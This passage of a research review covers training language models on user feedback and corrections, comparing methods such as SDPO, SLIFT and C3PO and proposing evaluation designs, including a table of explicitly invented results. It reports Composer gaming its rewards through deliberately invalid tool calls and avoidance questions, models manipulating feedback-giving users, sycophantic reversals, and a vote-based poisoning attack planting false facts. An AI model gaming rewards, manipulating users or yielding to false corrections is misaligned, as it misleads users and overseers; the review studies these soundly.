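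Kleine Buening and colleagues didn't measure recovery on the same models, so the published scores can't show whether SDPO made them better or worse at using a correction. An easy additional control would be to pair each answer with a follow-up from another conversation. If first answers improved just as much, the content of the users' messages could not be the reason.

### Whether the users' words add anything

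Jin and colleagues, most of them at Meta, ran a comparison that comes close to this. When a user in WildChat asked for another attempt and gave feedback, Llama-3.1-8B rewrote its answer using the feedback. The researchers then trained the model with direct preference optimization (DPO) to make the rewrite more probable relative to the original. For comparison, they trained another copy on rewrites made without the original answer or the feedback.

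| Test | Untrained | Rewrites without feedback | Rewrites with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against ChatGPT on held-out WildChat turns | 32.5% | 46.3% | 52.0% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length | 20.9% | 34.7% | 35.2% |
| Arena-Hard | 21.3 | 50.0 | 51.2 |

On AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, which test first answers, almost all of the gain appeared without any user feedback. The feedback added 0.5 points on AlpacaEval and 1.2 on Arena-Hard. It added 5.7 points on WildChat itself, where the judge also considered each user's known preferences and many of the turns came later in a conversation.

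Filtering the data seems to have mattered more than the feedback itself. Jin and colleagues used reward models, trained to score answers, to discard poor prompts and any rewrites that scored below the original answer. Without this filter, training on user feedback raised scores by only 2.5 points on the user-based tests and 3.3 on the standard ones.

The feedback had more effect on reasoning, but the users in that experiment were simulated. Jin and colleagues took 10,000 wrong solutions to mathematics problems in which people had marked the faulty steps. A simulated user then pointed to the faulty step without correcting it. After training on the rewrites, average first-attempt accuracy on four reasoning tests rose from 26.5% to 31.8%, with no feedback during the test. But the simulated users knew where the errors were, and the results don't include a model trained on rewrites without feedback.

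Liu, Zhang and Choi got mixed results with real feedback. They had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to requests that had drawn complaints, with or without seeing the complaint, and then fine-tuned two older 7-billion-parameter models, Vicuna and Mistral, on those answers. With WildChat data, showing GPT-4o-mini the complaint raised Vicuna's score on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short two-turn conversations, from 6.38 to 6.86. On WildBench, which has longer and more detailed requests, it lowered Vicuna's score from 27.97 to 23.38 and Mistral's from 51.66 to 31.80.

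They suggest that the models had learned to guess at wishes the user hadn't stated, which is unhelpful when the request is already clear. If a user complains that a chart's axes have no labels, adding labels by default is probably an improvement. But if the complaint is that the chart should be blue, a model that learns to make charts blue will annoy the next user.

#### Judges that miss the correction

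Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (September 2026) argue in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that the feedback is useful and that the usual evaluation hides its value. They had two models revise answers from 1,000 real examples, with and without the user's feedback. Gemini 3 Flash fixed the problem 89% of the time with feedback and 70% without it. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 53% and 26%.

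They then took the cases in which only the revision with feedback had fixed the problem and asked a stronger model which revision was better. It chose the one that fixed the problem in only 34% of Gemini's cases and 54% of Qwen's. It seemed to favor changes in style over changes in content. If so, benchmarks that rely on such judges, including AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, could miss some of what models learn from users.

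The evidence from real conversations is weaker than it looks, though, because another language model judged whether each revision had fixed the problem by checking it against the feedback. That gives an advantage to revisions written with the feedback in view. When a person labeled 63 of the real examples, agreement with the judge was only 0.24, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement rose to 0.81 on artificial examples in which the researchers had planted the errors. Feedback also helped both models on the artificial examples, but the judge chose the corrected answer in only 55% of Gemini's cases.

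Don-Yehiya and colleagues' results show that feedback improves second answers, but they didn't train any models. They expect the same to hold in training, which still has to be tested.

### How far a correction should reach

Even a correct complaint may apply to only one person. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a language model to label whether each piece of feedback should apply to everyone who makes the same request, and it labeled only 47.9% that way. In one of their examples, a user asks for a pasta recipe and later adds that it should be vegan. If a developer trains a model to include that change in its first answer, everyone who asks for a pasta recipe will get a vegan one.

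A model can also overgeneralize factual corrections. If it learns to leave 1 out of a sum of primes, it should also leave 1 out when someone asks for the primes below 50. But it should still include 1 when someone asks for the sum of all odd numbers below 20, which is 100. If the model answers 99, it has learned to drop the 1 instead of learning what a prime is.

Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024), in *RLVF*, developed a method called C3PO to prevent this. It starts with a single instruction, such as "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss." GPT-4 writes some requests to which the instruction applies and others that merely look similar, and a third group of unrelated requests comes from an existing dataset. The training loss is

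DPO loss on requests where the feedback applies + λ1 × fine-tuning loss on unrelated requests + λ2 × fine-tuning loss on similar-looking requests.

The first term trains the model to prefer answers that follow the feedback. The other two use the original model's own answers as targets, so the model learns to keep its existing behavior. A model trained with C3PO followed the feedback about as well as one with the instruction in its prompt, and the method reduced overgeneralization by 30%.

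C3PO needs a clear instruction, which users seldom write, while SDPO works without one but doesn't explicitly limit how far a change should spread. In one experiment by Kleine Buening and colleagues, a simulated user wanted short, casual answers for beginners. After 50 interactions, the trained model beat the original more than 85% of the time by that user's standards. Learning this fast is useful in a personal copy of a model but risky in a shared one.

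In *Hypotheses-Guided Self Distillation for Continual Personalization*, Hwang, Mitra and colleagues (2026) make the related criticism that training on raw histories leaves it unclear which preferences the model has learned. Their method keeps a written list of guesses about the user, each with a confidence score, and revises the list as evidence arrives. It did better than self-distillation on raw histories in eight of nine comparisons, often by only a few points.

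#### Splitting a message into parts

*Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan et al., August 2026) introduced SLIFT, a method that separates the parts of a message before training on them. Suppose a user asks for an explanation, in at most 100 words, of how a computer's memory differs from its storage. The model writes 160 words and says that memory keeps its contents when the power is off. The user replies, "No, memory loses its contents. And that's too long. Could you compare it to a kitchen? Also, write me a poem about autumn."

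SLIFT would divide this reply into four parts and compare each with the original request. Let V(x) be the set of fully valid answers to request x, and V(x; c) the subset that also satisfies comment c.

| Part of the message | Test | Label | What SLIFT does with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory loses its contents | V(x; c) = V(x), since every valid answer gets this right | Fix | Trains it into the default answer |
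| Too long | V(x; c) = V(x), since the request set the limit | Fix | Trains it into the default answer |
| Compare it to a kitchen | V(x; c) is smaller than V(x) but not empty | Spec | Trains a separate component to decide when such a change would help |
| Write a poem | Not about the requested answer | Null | Ignores it |

In WildFB, a dataset of real user feedback from WildChat, Qwen3-8B labeled 19.4% of the feedback parts Fix, 42.9% Spec and 37.7% Null. By this count, only about a fifth of this feedback should change the default answer.

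SLIFT has two adapters, small sets of extra weights added to a frozen model. The first, the Generalist, learns from the Fix parts by self-distillation, with a penalty that keeps it close to the original model's behavior without feedback. The second, the Specialist, reads the request and the Generalist's answer and either approves the answer or suggests a change. If it suggests a change, the Generalist revises its answer once before the user sees it.

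Li and colleagues tested SLIFT on MemoryBench, where a language model plays the user, and on WildFB. On MemoryBench, it raised Qwen3-8B's average score from 49.17 to 55.85 and that of Ministral3-14B from 49.81 to 53.22. SDPO did much less, scoring 49.56 and 48.69. For Ministral, Li and colleagues also report how much of the gain came from each adapter:

| Test | Gain from the Generalist | Further gain from the Specialist |
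|---|---|---|
| MemoryBench, average | +1.61 | +1.80 |
| IFEval | +1.36 | +2.43 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | +0.45 | +2.08 |
| MMLU-Pro | −0.11 | 0.00 |
| WildFB, win rate against logged answers | +0.77 | +0.31 |

The last four rows are for models trained on real feedback. On IFEval and AlpacaEval, most of the gain came from the Specialist, which changed about 13% of answers on IFEval and 12% on AlpacaEval. The model therefore improved more by checking its draft than by writing a better one. The user still receives a better first answer, but producing it takes some extra computation.

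#### What removing parts of SLIFT shows

Li and colleagues removed parts of the method in turn, again using Ministral. Labeling each message as a whole lowered the IFEval score from 69.71% to 67.89%. Hiding the original request during labeling lowered it to 67.34%. The largest drop, to 57.63%, came from training the Specialist only on examples that needed a change, which left out answers it should approve. STaR's training data also lacked such answers.

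The results give less support to the idea that optional requests harm the default answer. The model scored 67.62% on IFEval when Li and colleagues trained both Fix and Spec parts into the Generalist and dropped the Specialist, and 67.28% when they discarded the Spec parts entirely. The two versions also scored within half a point of each other on AlpacaEval and MemoryBench. Either the optional requests did little harm or these tests can't detect it. A test like C3PO's, with requests that only look relevant, would be a better way to find out.

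Simulated feedback was also much easier to learn from. Another language model judged whether each piece of feedback was relevant, specific, well supported and possible to act on. By that standard, 97.0% of MemoryBench tasks had fully usable feedback, compared with 50.4% of WildFB tasks. Matching the two datasets for type of task hardly narrowed the gap. Results with simulated users therefore probably overstate what the same method would gain from real ones.

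### When the user is wrong

Training on a mistaken correction can do harm in two ways. The model may learn to abandon right answers when people object, or it may learn the mistake itself and repeat it to other users who never raised the subject.

#### Learning to give way

How often a model should give way depends on how often it is wrong. Suppose users object to half of all wrong answers and to 5% of right ones. If an older model was right 60% of the time, 87% of the objections in its logs are justified, and it should usually have given way. If a newer model is right 95% of the time and users behave the same way, only 34% of objections are justified, because there are so few wrong answers to object to. A newer model that learned from the old logs to trust objections would do more harm than good by giving way to all of them.

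Current models often change their answers too easily when challenged. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which models reversed their answers about 46% of the time after being asked "are you sure?", and accuracy fell by an average of 17%. The rate varies greatly between models. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) used questions that the models had shown they could answer, and found that an objection with no content changed 0.8% of answers from Gemma-2-9B, 10.7% from Mistral-7B and 38.6% from Llama-3.1-8B.

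*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reports that post-training, which turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, made models more likely to give up correct answers when a user doubted them without giving a reason. The effect was already present after supervised fine-tuning. When the user proposed a different answer, the post-trained models adopted it in 61% to 100% of cases. Most did so about as often when they had been confident as when they had been unsure. Qwen2.5 was the exception, following the user only about a quarter of the time on the questions it was surest of.

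Training models to ignore objections would be too simple, since some objections help. In *Not One Belief* (2026), challenges that gave no new information led models to abandon right answers but not to correct wrong ones. *Room to Reconsider* (2026), however, finds that the balance between harm and benefit depends on how much the model may write before it answers again. With room to reason, a model can correct itself even after an uninformative challenge. A test that allows only a one-word reply may therefore make a model look more submissive than it is in ordinary use.

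*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tests both cases, arguing for a false answer when the model was right and for the true answer when the model was wrong. These experiments show that models often give way when challenged and that post-training can make this more common, but none isolates the effect of training on user corrections. Training on logs full of justified complaints could plausibly also make models give way more often, but a developer would have to measure that.

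#### Repeating the user's mistake

Suppose the model correctly answers 77 in the prime-number example, and the user insists that 1 is prime and the sum is 78. If this persuades the model, the probability of 77 might fall from 0.9 to 0.3 under the hindsight policy. SDPO then gives the right answer an advantage of log(0.3/0.9), about −1.1, and makes it less likely for everyone who asks. If the user's claim doesn't persuade the model, the probability hardly changes and SDPO has little effect. A model that resists false corrections in conversation is therefore safer to train this way.

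SLIFT offers some protection, because it labels comments that conflict with the request as Null. But the frozen model assigns the labels, so it can still label a false claim as a Fix if it mistakes the claim for a true one.

The clearest evidence that one user can change a shared model comes from deliberate attacks. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) showed that an ordinary user could plant false information in a model that learns from votes, using only prompts and the upvote and downvote buttons. The attacker prompts the model until it happens to produce the desired claim, then upvotes it. After preference tuning, the model's behavior changes for all users. The researchers used this method to plant invented facts and false financial news, and to make the model write less secure code.

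A few users can also cause harm without intending to. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) used simulated users, some of whom rewarded harmful answers, for example because they liked having their views confirmed. Even when only a very small share of users did this, reinforcement learning could produce a model that manipulated them in particular. This might barely show in an average satisfaction score.

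Both experiments used approval as the training signal instead of written corrections. Researchers don't yet know how often users' honest mistakes in ordinary conversations end up in a model's first answers. Mistakes that many people share are probably the most dangerous, because agreement among users would make them look correct.

### Training on live users

Companies say little in public about how they use follow-up messages. One of the more detailed accounts comes from Cursor, which makes a coding tool with its own model, Composer. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (March 2026), Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how the company turns users' responses into rewards and can release an updated model as often as every five hours. Because the cycle is so short, nearly all the training data comes from the current model, which avoids the problem of old answers in WildChat. They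 still call the signal noisy and say they need large batches to see progress.

In Cursor's test with real users, the share of agent edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%. Better first answers could explain the drop in complaints, but so could errors that are harder to spot. Cursor doesn't report accuracy or recovery separately.

In *Train on anonymized "successful user-correction" events*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a user asked the company to treat successful corrections as a separate training signal. A reply on Cursor's behalf said the company already looks for signs of whether the user was "ultimately happy with the result" and uses them in training, and called separate labels for corrections an interesting idea. If the reward depends mainly on how the user feels at the end, it has the same weakness as any scheme that gives full reward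 for a late success.

Jackson and colleagues also describe two ways Composer learned to exploit its rewards. They initially discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided the penalty. They fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

Later, Composer began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. A question is often the right first answer to a vague request, but here the model was asking questions in place of difficult work. Cursor noticed because it was tracking how often the model edited code, and it changed the reward to stop that rate from falling.

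## How to choose a training design and test whether it worked

A developer can settle most of the design before training anything. The design depends on where the feedback will come from, whether the first answer or the repaired one matters, whether anything can check the answers, and how the model already responds to feedback.

### Decisions to make before training

The choice of training design depends first on whether feedback will be available when people use the model. A coding agent can run the compiler before it replies, so its final program is what matters, and a wrong first draft only delays the reply. Multi-turn training suits this case because it trains the same loop that the agent will run. If extra attempts are slow or expensive, the reward should shrink with each turn. If feedback exists only in training, as with annotators' critiques, users get the first answer as it stands,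 and much of multi-turn training would teach a repair skill that nobody will use.

Many products fall in between, because some users object to mistakes and others don't. The developer then has to decide which answer to improve.

If the goal is better first answers, single-turn training is the sensible place to start. It needs no critic, and in most direct comparisons it improved first answers as much as multi-turn training did. A method aimed at the first answer, such as self-distillation or training the model to predict the critique, is worth adding when the feedback contains more than a right-or-wrong verdict, or when the model succeeds so rarely that it learns little from rewards alone.

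A model needs multi-turn training to get better at recovery, which is sometimes the only possible goal. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Contextual Inertia*, tested conversations in which the user states a math problem with wrong figures and then corrects them. The model could not have answered correctly at first without guessing the right figures. Training on the last reply with GRPO raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy in these conversations from 66.9% to 83.6%.

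If the first answer and the repair both matter, the developer can reward each separately, or run a first-answer method alongside ordinary multi-turn training, as Song and colleagues did.

If a program or an answer key can check the answers, reinforcement learning can use the result as its reward. Otherwise, the model has to learn from the text of the feedback, for example by scoring its first answer in light of that feedback. To train later answers, Chen, Zhang and colleagues merge everything the user has said into a single message and reward the model's last reply according to the probability the original model assigns it as a reply to that message. In their training runs, this worked about as well without an answer checker as with one. The method relies on the model doing better when it gets all the information at once, so they trained only on conversations where that was true. Even without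 an automatic checker, the developer needs a few hundred hand-checked test questions to tell whether the answers became more accurate or just more agreeable.

Finally, the developer can easily test whether the model already knows how to use the feedback by collecting the untrained model's mistakes and asking it to revise each one twice, once after the real feedback and once after "try again". If the real feedback leads to clearly more repairs, self-distillation has an improvement to transfer to the first answer. If it doesn't, the revised answers are hardly worth imitating, and the model should first learn to use feedback through multi-turn training, or learn to predict the critiques.

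In Song and colleagues' experiments, critiques helped the untrained model a lot on MATH500 but not at all on Shortest Path. Self-distillation still worked on Shortest Path, probably because the multi-turn training run alongside it taught the model to use critiques.

A better teacher may not help a student model that ignores feedback. In experiments by Cupiał and colleagues, gains varied much more between students than between teachers on all four kinds of problem.

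### The smallest useful comparison

Five versions of the model are enough to separate the main explanations for a gain.

| Version | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Untrained | The starting point |
| Single-turn training | What practice on these questions achieves without feedback |
| Multi-turn training with the real feedback | What the exchanges add |
| Multi-turn training with an uninformative message | How much of that comes from having another attempt |
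| A method aimed at the first answer | Whether the feedback can help first answers more directly |

Song and colleagues' experiments come closest to this, but they don't report second answers for the model with single-turn training.

The uninformative message should appear exactly when the real feedback would. If it appears only after wrong answers, the model can infer from it that its answer was wrong, so the comparison isolates what the critique adds to that information. An ordinary sentence such as "Try again" is better than a blank message. Liu, Wang and colleagues trained one model with "try again" messages and another with blank ones, and the first did more than 8% better at its peak. A blank control could therefore make a critique's content look more valuable than it is.

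All the trained versions should get the same questions and generate the same number of tokens. If half of first answers are wrong and only those get a second attempt, eight exchanges contain about 12 answers, so the single-turn run should generate 12 answers for every eight multi-turn exchanges. This ratio changes as the model improves, so the simplest rule is to stop every run at the same total number of tokens. The critic's tokens should be counted separately because the trained model doesn't generate them.

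The test should use unseen questions, score both the first answer and the repair, and give every version of the model identical prompts, because prompt changes alone can shift scores substantially. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* reports that pasting the conversation history into one user message, instead of using the model's normal chat format, lowered multi-turn scores by 6 to 8 points. With Qwen3-4B, adding a few instructions to the system prompt helped at least as much as reinforcement learning usually does.

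### Reading an invented set of results

The numbers below are invented. Suppose the test has 2,000 unseen questions, and a critique follows every wrong first answer. Each figure is an average over three training runs that differ by about a point. "Shared mistakes" are 600 of the untrained model's wrong answers to questions that every version gets wrong in a fresh conversation.

| Version (invented results) | First answer | After a critique | Recovery rate | Shared mistakes repaired |
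|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 40% | 58% | 30% | 20% |
| Single-turn training | 52% | 62% | 21% | 12% |
| Multi-turn, critiques | 53% | 77% | 51% | 44% |
| Multi-turn, "try again" | 52% | 68% | 33% | 24% |
| First-answer method | 61% | 79% | 46% | 42% |

The untrained model goes from 40% to 58% after a critique. Some of that gain may come simply from trying again. The test described earlier would show whether it does.

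Single-turn training raises first-answer accuracy to 52%, the baseline the other methods have to beat. It also lowers the repair rate on the shared mistakes from 20% to 12%. Every version of the model is tested on the same mistakes, so the drop can't come from a harder set of remaining errors. The model has become worse at revising, which fits the evidence that single-turn training makes models repeat themselves.

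The model given multi-turn training with critiques scores 53% on first answers, a one-point lead that is too small to be meaningful on a test of this size. But it repairs 44% of the shared mistakes, more than twice as many as the untrained model.

When "try again" replaces the critiques, the model's first answers are just as good, but it repairs only 24% of the shared mistakes. So the content of the critiques accounts for most of the improvement in repairs and none in first answers.

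The first-answer method reaches 61%, nine points above single-turn training. It has a lower recovery rate than multi-turn training with critiques, but it repairs almost as many of the mistakes that both methods make. Its recovery rate is therefore lower mostly because the questions it gets wrong at first are harder.

Ordinary multi-turn training on these conversations taught the model to repair its answers, while the first-answer method also improved its first attempts. If users read the first answer, the first-answer method is the better choice. For an agent that always gets a critique before it replies, final accuracy is 79% with the first-answer method and 77% with multi-turn training, so the simpler multi-turn run might be good enough, though it would need a second attempt on 47 questions in 100 instead of 39.

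Before paying for more critiques, I would add one more run that uses the first-answer method with "try again" messages instead of critiques. If that run also scored 61%, the gain would have come from imitating successful second attempts, and the critiques would be unnecessary.

### Signs of trouble and how to check them

#### Second answers improve while first answers stay flat

Relying on repairs is harmless if the feedback will be available in use. Otherwise, the developer should measure how often the model now repairs its mistakes and work out how much more reward a right first answer gets than a wrong one. If the difference is small, answers that become right only after feedback should get less reward. Reading about 50 first answers also helps, because the model may have learned to open with the same stock reply and rely on the correction that follows.

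#### First answers get worse

In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained models for conversations in which users reveal a problem's details gradually. Training raised Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy in these conversations from 39.2% to 60.4%, but lowered it from 60.2% to 52.6% when the model got the same details in one message. Four larger models lost at most 4.4 points in the one-message setting, which is hard to distinguish from noise on about 100 problems.

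Developers can check for this by measuring first-attempt accuracy at every saved checkpoint and counting wrong answers separately from replies that contain no answer. The separate counts matter because a model that asks unnecessary questions needs a different remedy from one that makes more mistakes. After the first stage of this training, which taught the models to ask for missing details, they tended to put off answering too often.

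#### Second answers copy the first

Chen, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o trace the errors in conversations about tasks that the model being tested usually solved when given all the information at once. GPT-4o attributed 70% to 90% of the errors to that model's earlier replies. The final reply also resembled the one before it about as closely in failed conversations as in successful ones.

A model that often repeats its first answer doesn't necessarily have a problem, since it should keep a right answer. The developer should measure how often the model repeats right first answers and, separately, how often it repeats wrong ones. If the two rates are similar, the model isn't distinguishing answers that need to change from those that don't. Chen, Zhang and colleagues' training made later answers less similar to earlier ones mainly in conversations that had gone badly.

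#### The feedback gives away the solution

A critic that can see the answer may reveal it. If it does, the recovery rate measures copying. Klissarov and colleagues searched each critique for the solution text and had a language model judge whether the critique revealed it. *MulFeRL* prompts its critic to identify errors and suggest repairs without giving the answer. Cupiał and colleagues normally hid the solution from their teachers because smaller models tend to leak it.

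Partial hints are harder to catch, so it helps to report recovery separately for more and less explicit feedback. In *StudentSim*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to imitate individual chess players, including their responses to a tutor. The models chose the recommended move 99.6% of the time after the tutor explained the error and its correction, but 76.5% of the time after leading questions that didn't name the move.

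#### Gains appear only on training questions

Song and colleagues generated 20,000 puzzles of each kind and kept 200 for testing, which guards against memorized answers. This test doesn't show whether the model learned anything beyond that kind of puzzle, so the developer should also test a related task. When Klissarov and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B on mathematics and tested it on programming, single-turn training barely helped, but multi-turn training improved later answers. With real logs, the developer should put all of a user's conversations in either the training set or the test set, because people often ask similar questions again.

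#### First-answer training removes the ability to revise

In Song and colleagues' results for Knights and Knaves, self-distillation didn't make the model worse at revising. Assuming right answers stayed right, the self-distilled model repaired 47% of its remaining mistakes after a critique, compared with 44% for the model given ordinary multi-turn training. On Shortest Path, it repaired 36%, compared with 73%. But it had far fewer mistakes left on that task, and they may have been harder, so only testing both models on the same mistakes could show whether it had become worse at revising. If it had, the remedy would be to put more multi-turn exchanges back into training.

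### When to mix single-turn and multi-turn data

Mixing makes sense when users will read the first answer and some of them will reply with corrections. A small share of multi-turn data may be enough. Yang and colleagues varied the share of two-turn examples while training their chess models, with these results:

| Share of two-turn examples | First response matches the player's own move | Recommended move after guidance |
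|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.490 | 0.167 |
| 2.5% | 0.489 | 0.826 |
| 5% | 0.488 | 0.849 |
| 10% | 0.489 | 0.816 |
| 20% | 0.487 | 0.859 |
| 40% | 0.491 | 0.878 |
| 80% | 0.487 | 0.857 |

When only 2.5% of the training data was in two-turn form, the models followed guidance almost as well as they ever would, and their first responses didn't change. But those responses were scored on whether they matched a particular player's move, even when that move was bad, so the experiment can't show that adding two-turn data leaves accuracy unharmed. Following a tutor's advice is also easier than finding an error after being told to "try again". Part of the improvement in following guidance may be due to format, since before the researchers added a fixed request for a move, some runs failed because the model stopped after its reasoning without giving one.

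Experiments in *TurnWise* suggest more caution. Fine-tuning on only 10,000 multi-turn conversations lowered the score on each single-turn test by about five points, while adding the same number to preference tuning changed the scores by about one point at most. *TurnWise* suggests that fine-tuning depends more on data quality than preference tuning does. But the preference-tuning run kept its full set of existing data, while the fine-tuning run continued training on the new conversations, so the data mix may explain some of the difference.

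Adding multi-turn data can even lower multi-turn performance, as it did in the tool-calling study. The study suggests that mistakes in the earlier turns may have made the conversations poor training material. A developer should read a sample of such conversations before increasing their share of the training data.

The kind of single-turn data matters too. *Magnet* (2025) kept 20,000 single-turn tool calls and 8,000 multi-turn samples fixed, and varied the number of single-turn requests for which tools were missing or irrelevant. Adding more of these requests helped the model recognize such cases but reduced its success in multi-turn tasks. The best balance came when they made up about 15% to 17% of the data, but the exact figure is uncertain because there were only 200 test cases of each kind.

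None of these experiments varied the mix in reinforcement learning while measuring the accuracy of both answers. The reward calculation at least gives a starting point. Suppose a share s of the training questions allows only one answer, and the rest allow a second attempt with full reward for a late success. If the model repairs a share q of its mistakes, a right first answer is worth, on average,

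s × 1 + (1 − s) × (1 − q) = 1 − (1 − s)q

more than a wrong one. At q = 0.9, making half the questions single-turn raises this from 0.1 to 0.55, the same as halving the reward for late successes. As with random attempt limits, the prompt must not reveal which questions allow a second attempt. A reasonable first experiment would compare shares of 0%, 50% and 90% single-turn questions at the same token budget.
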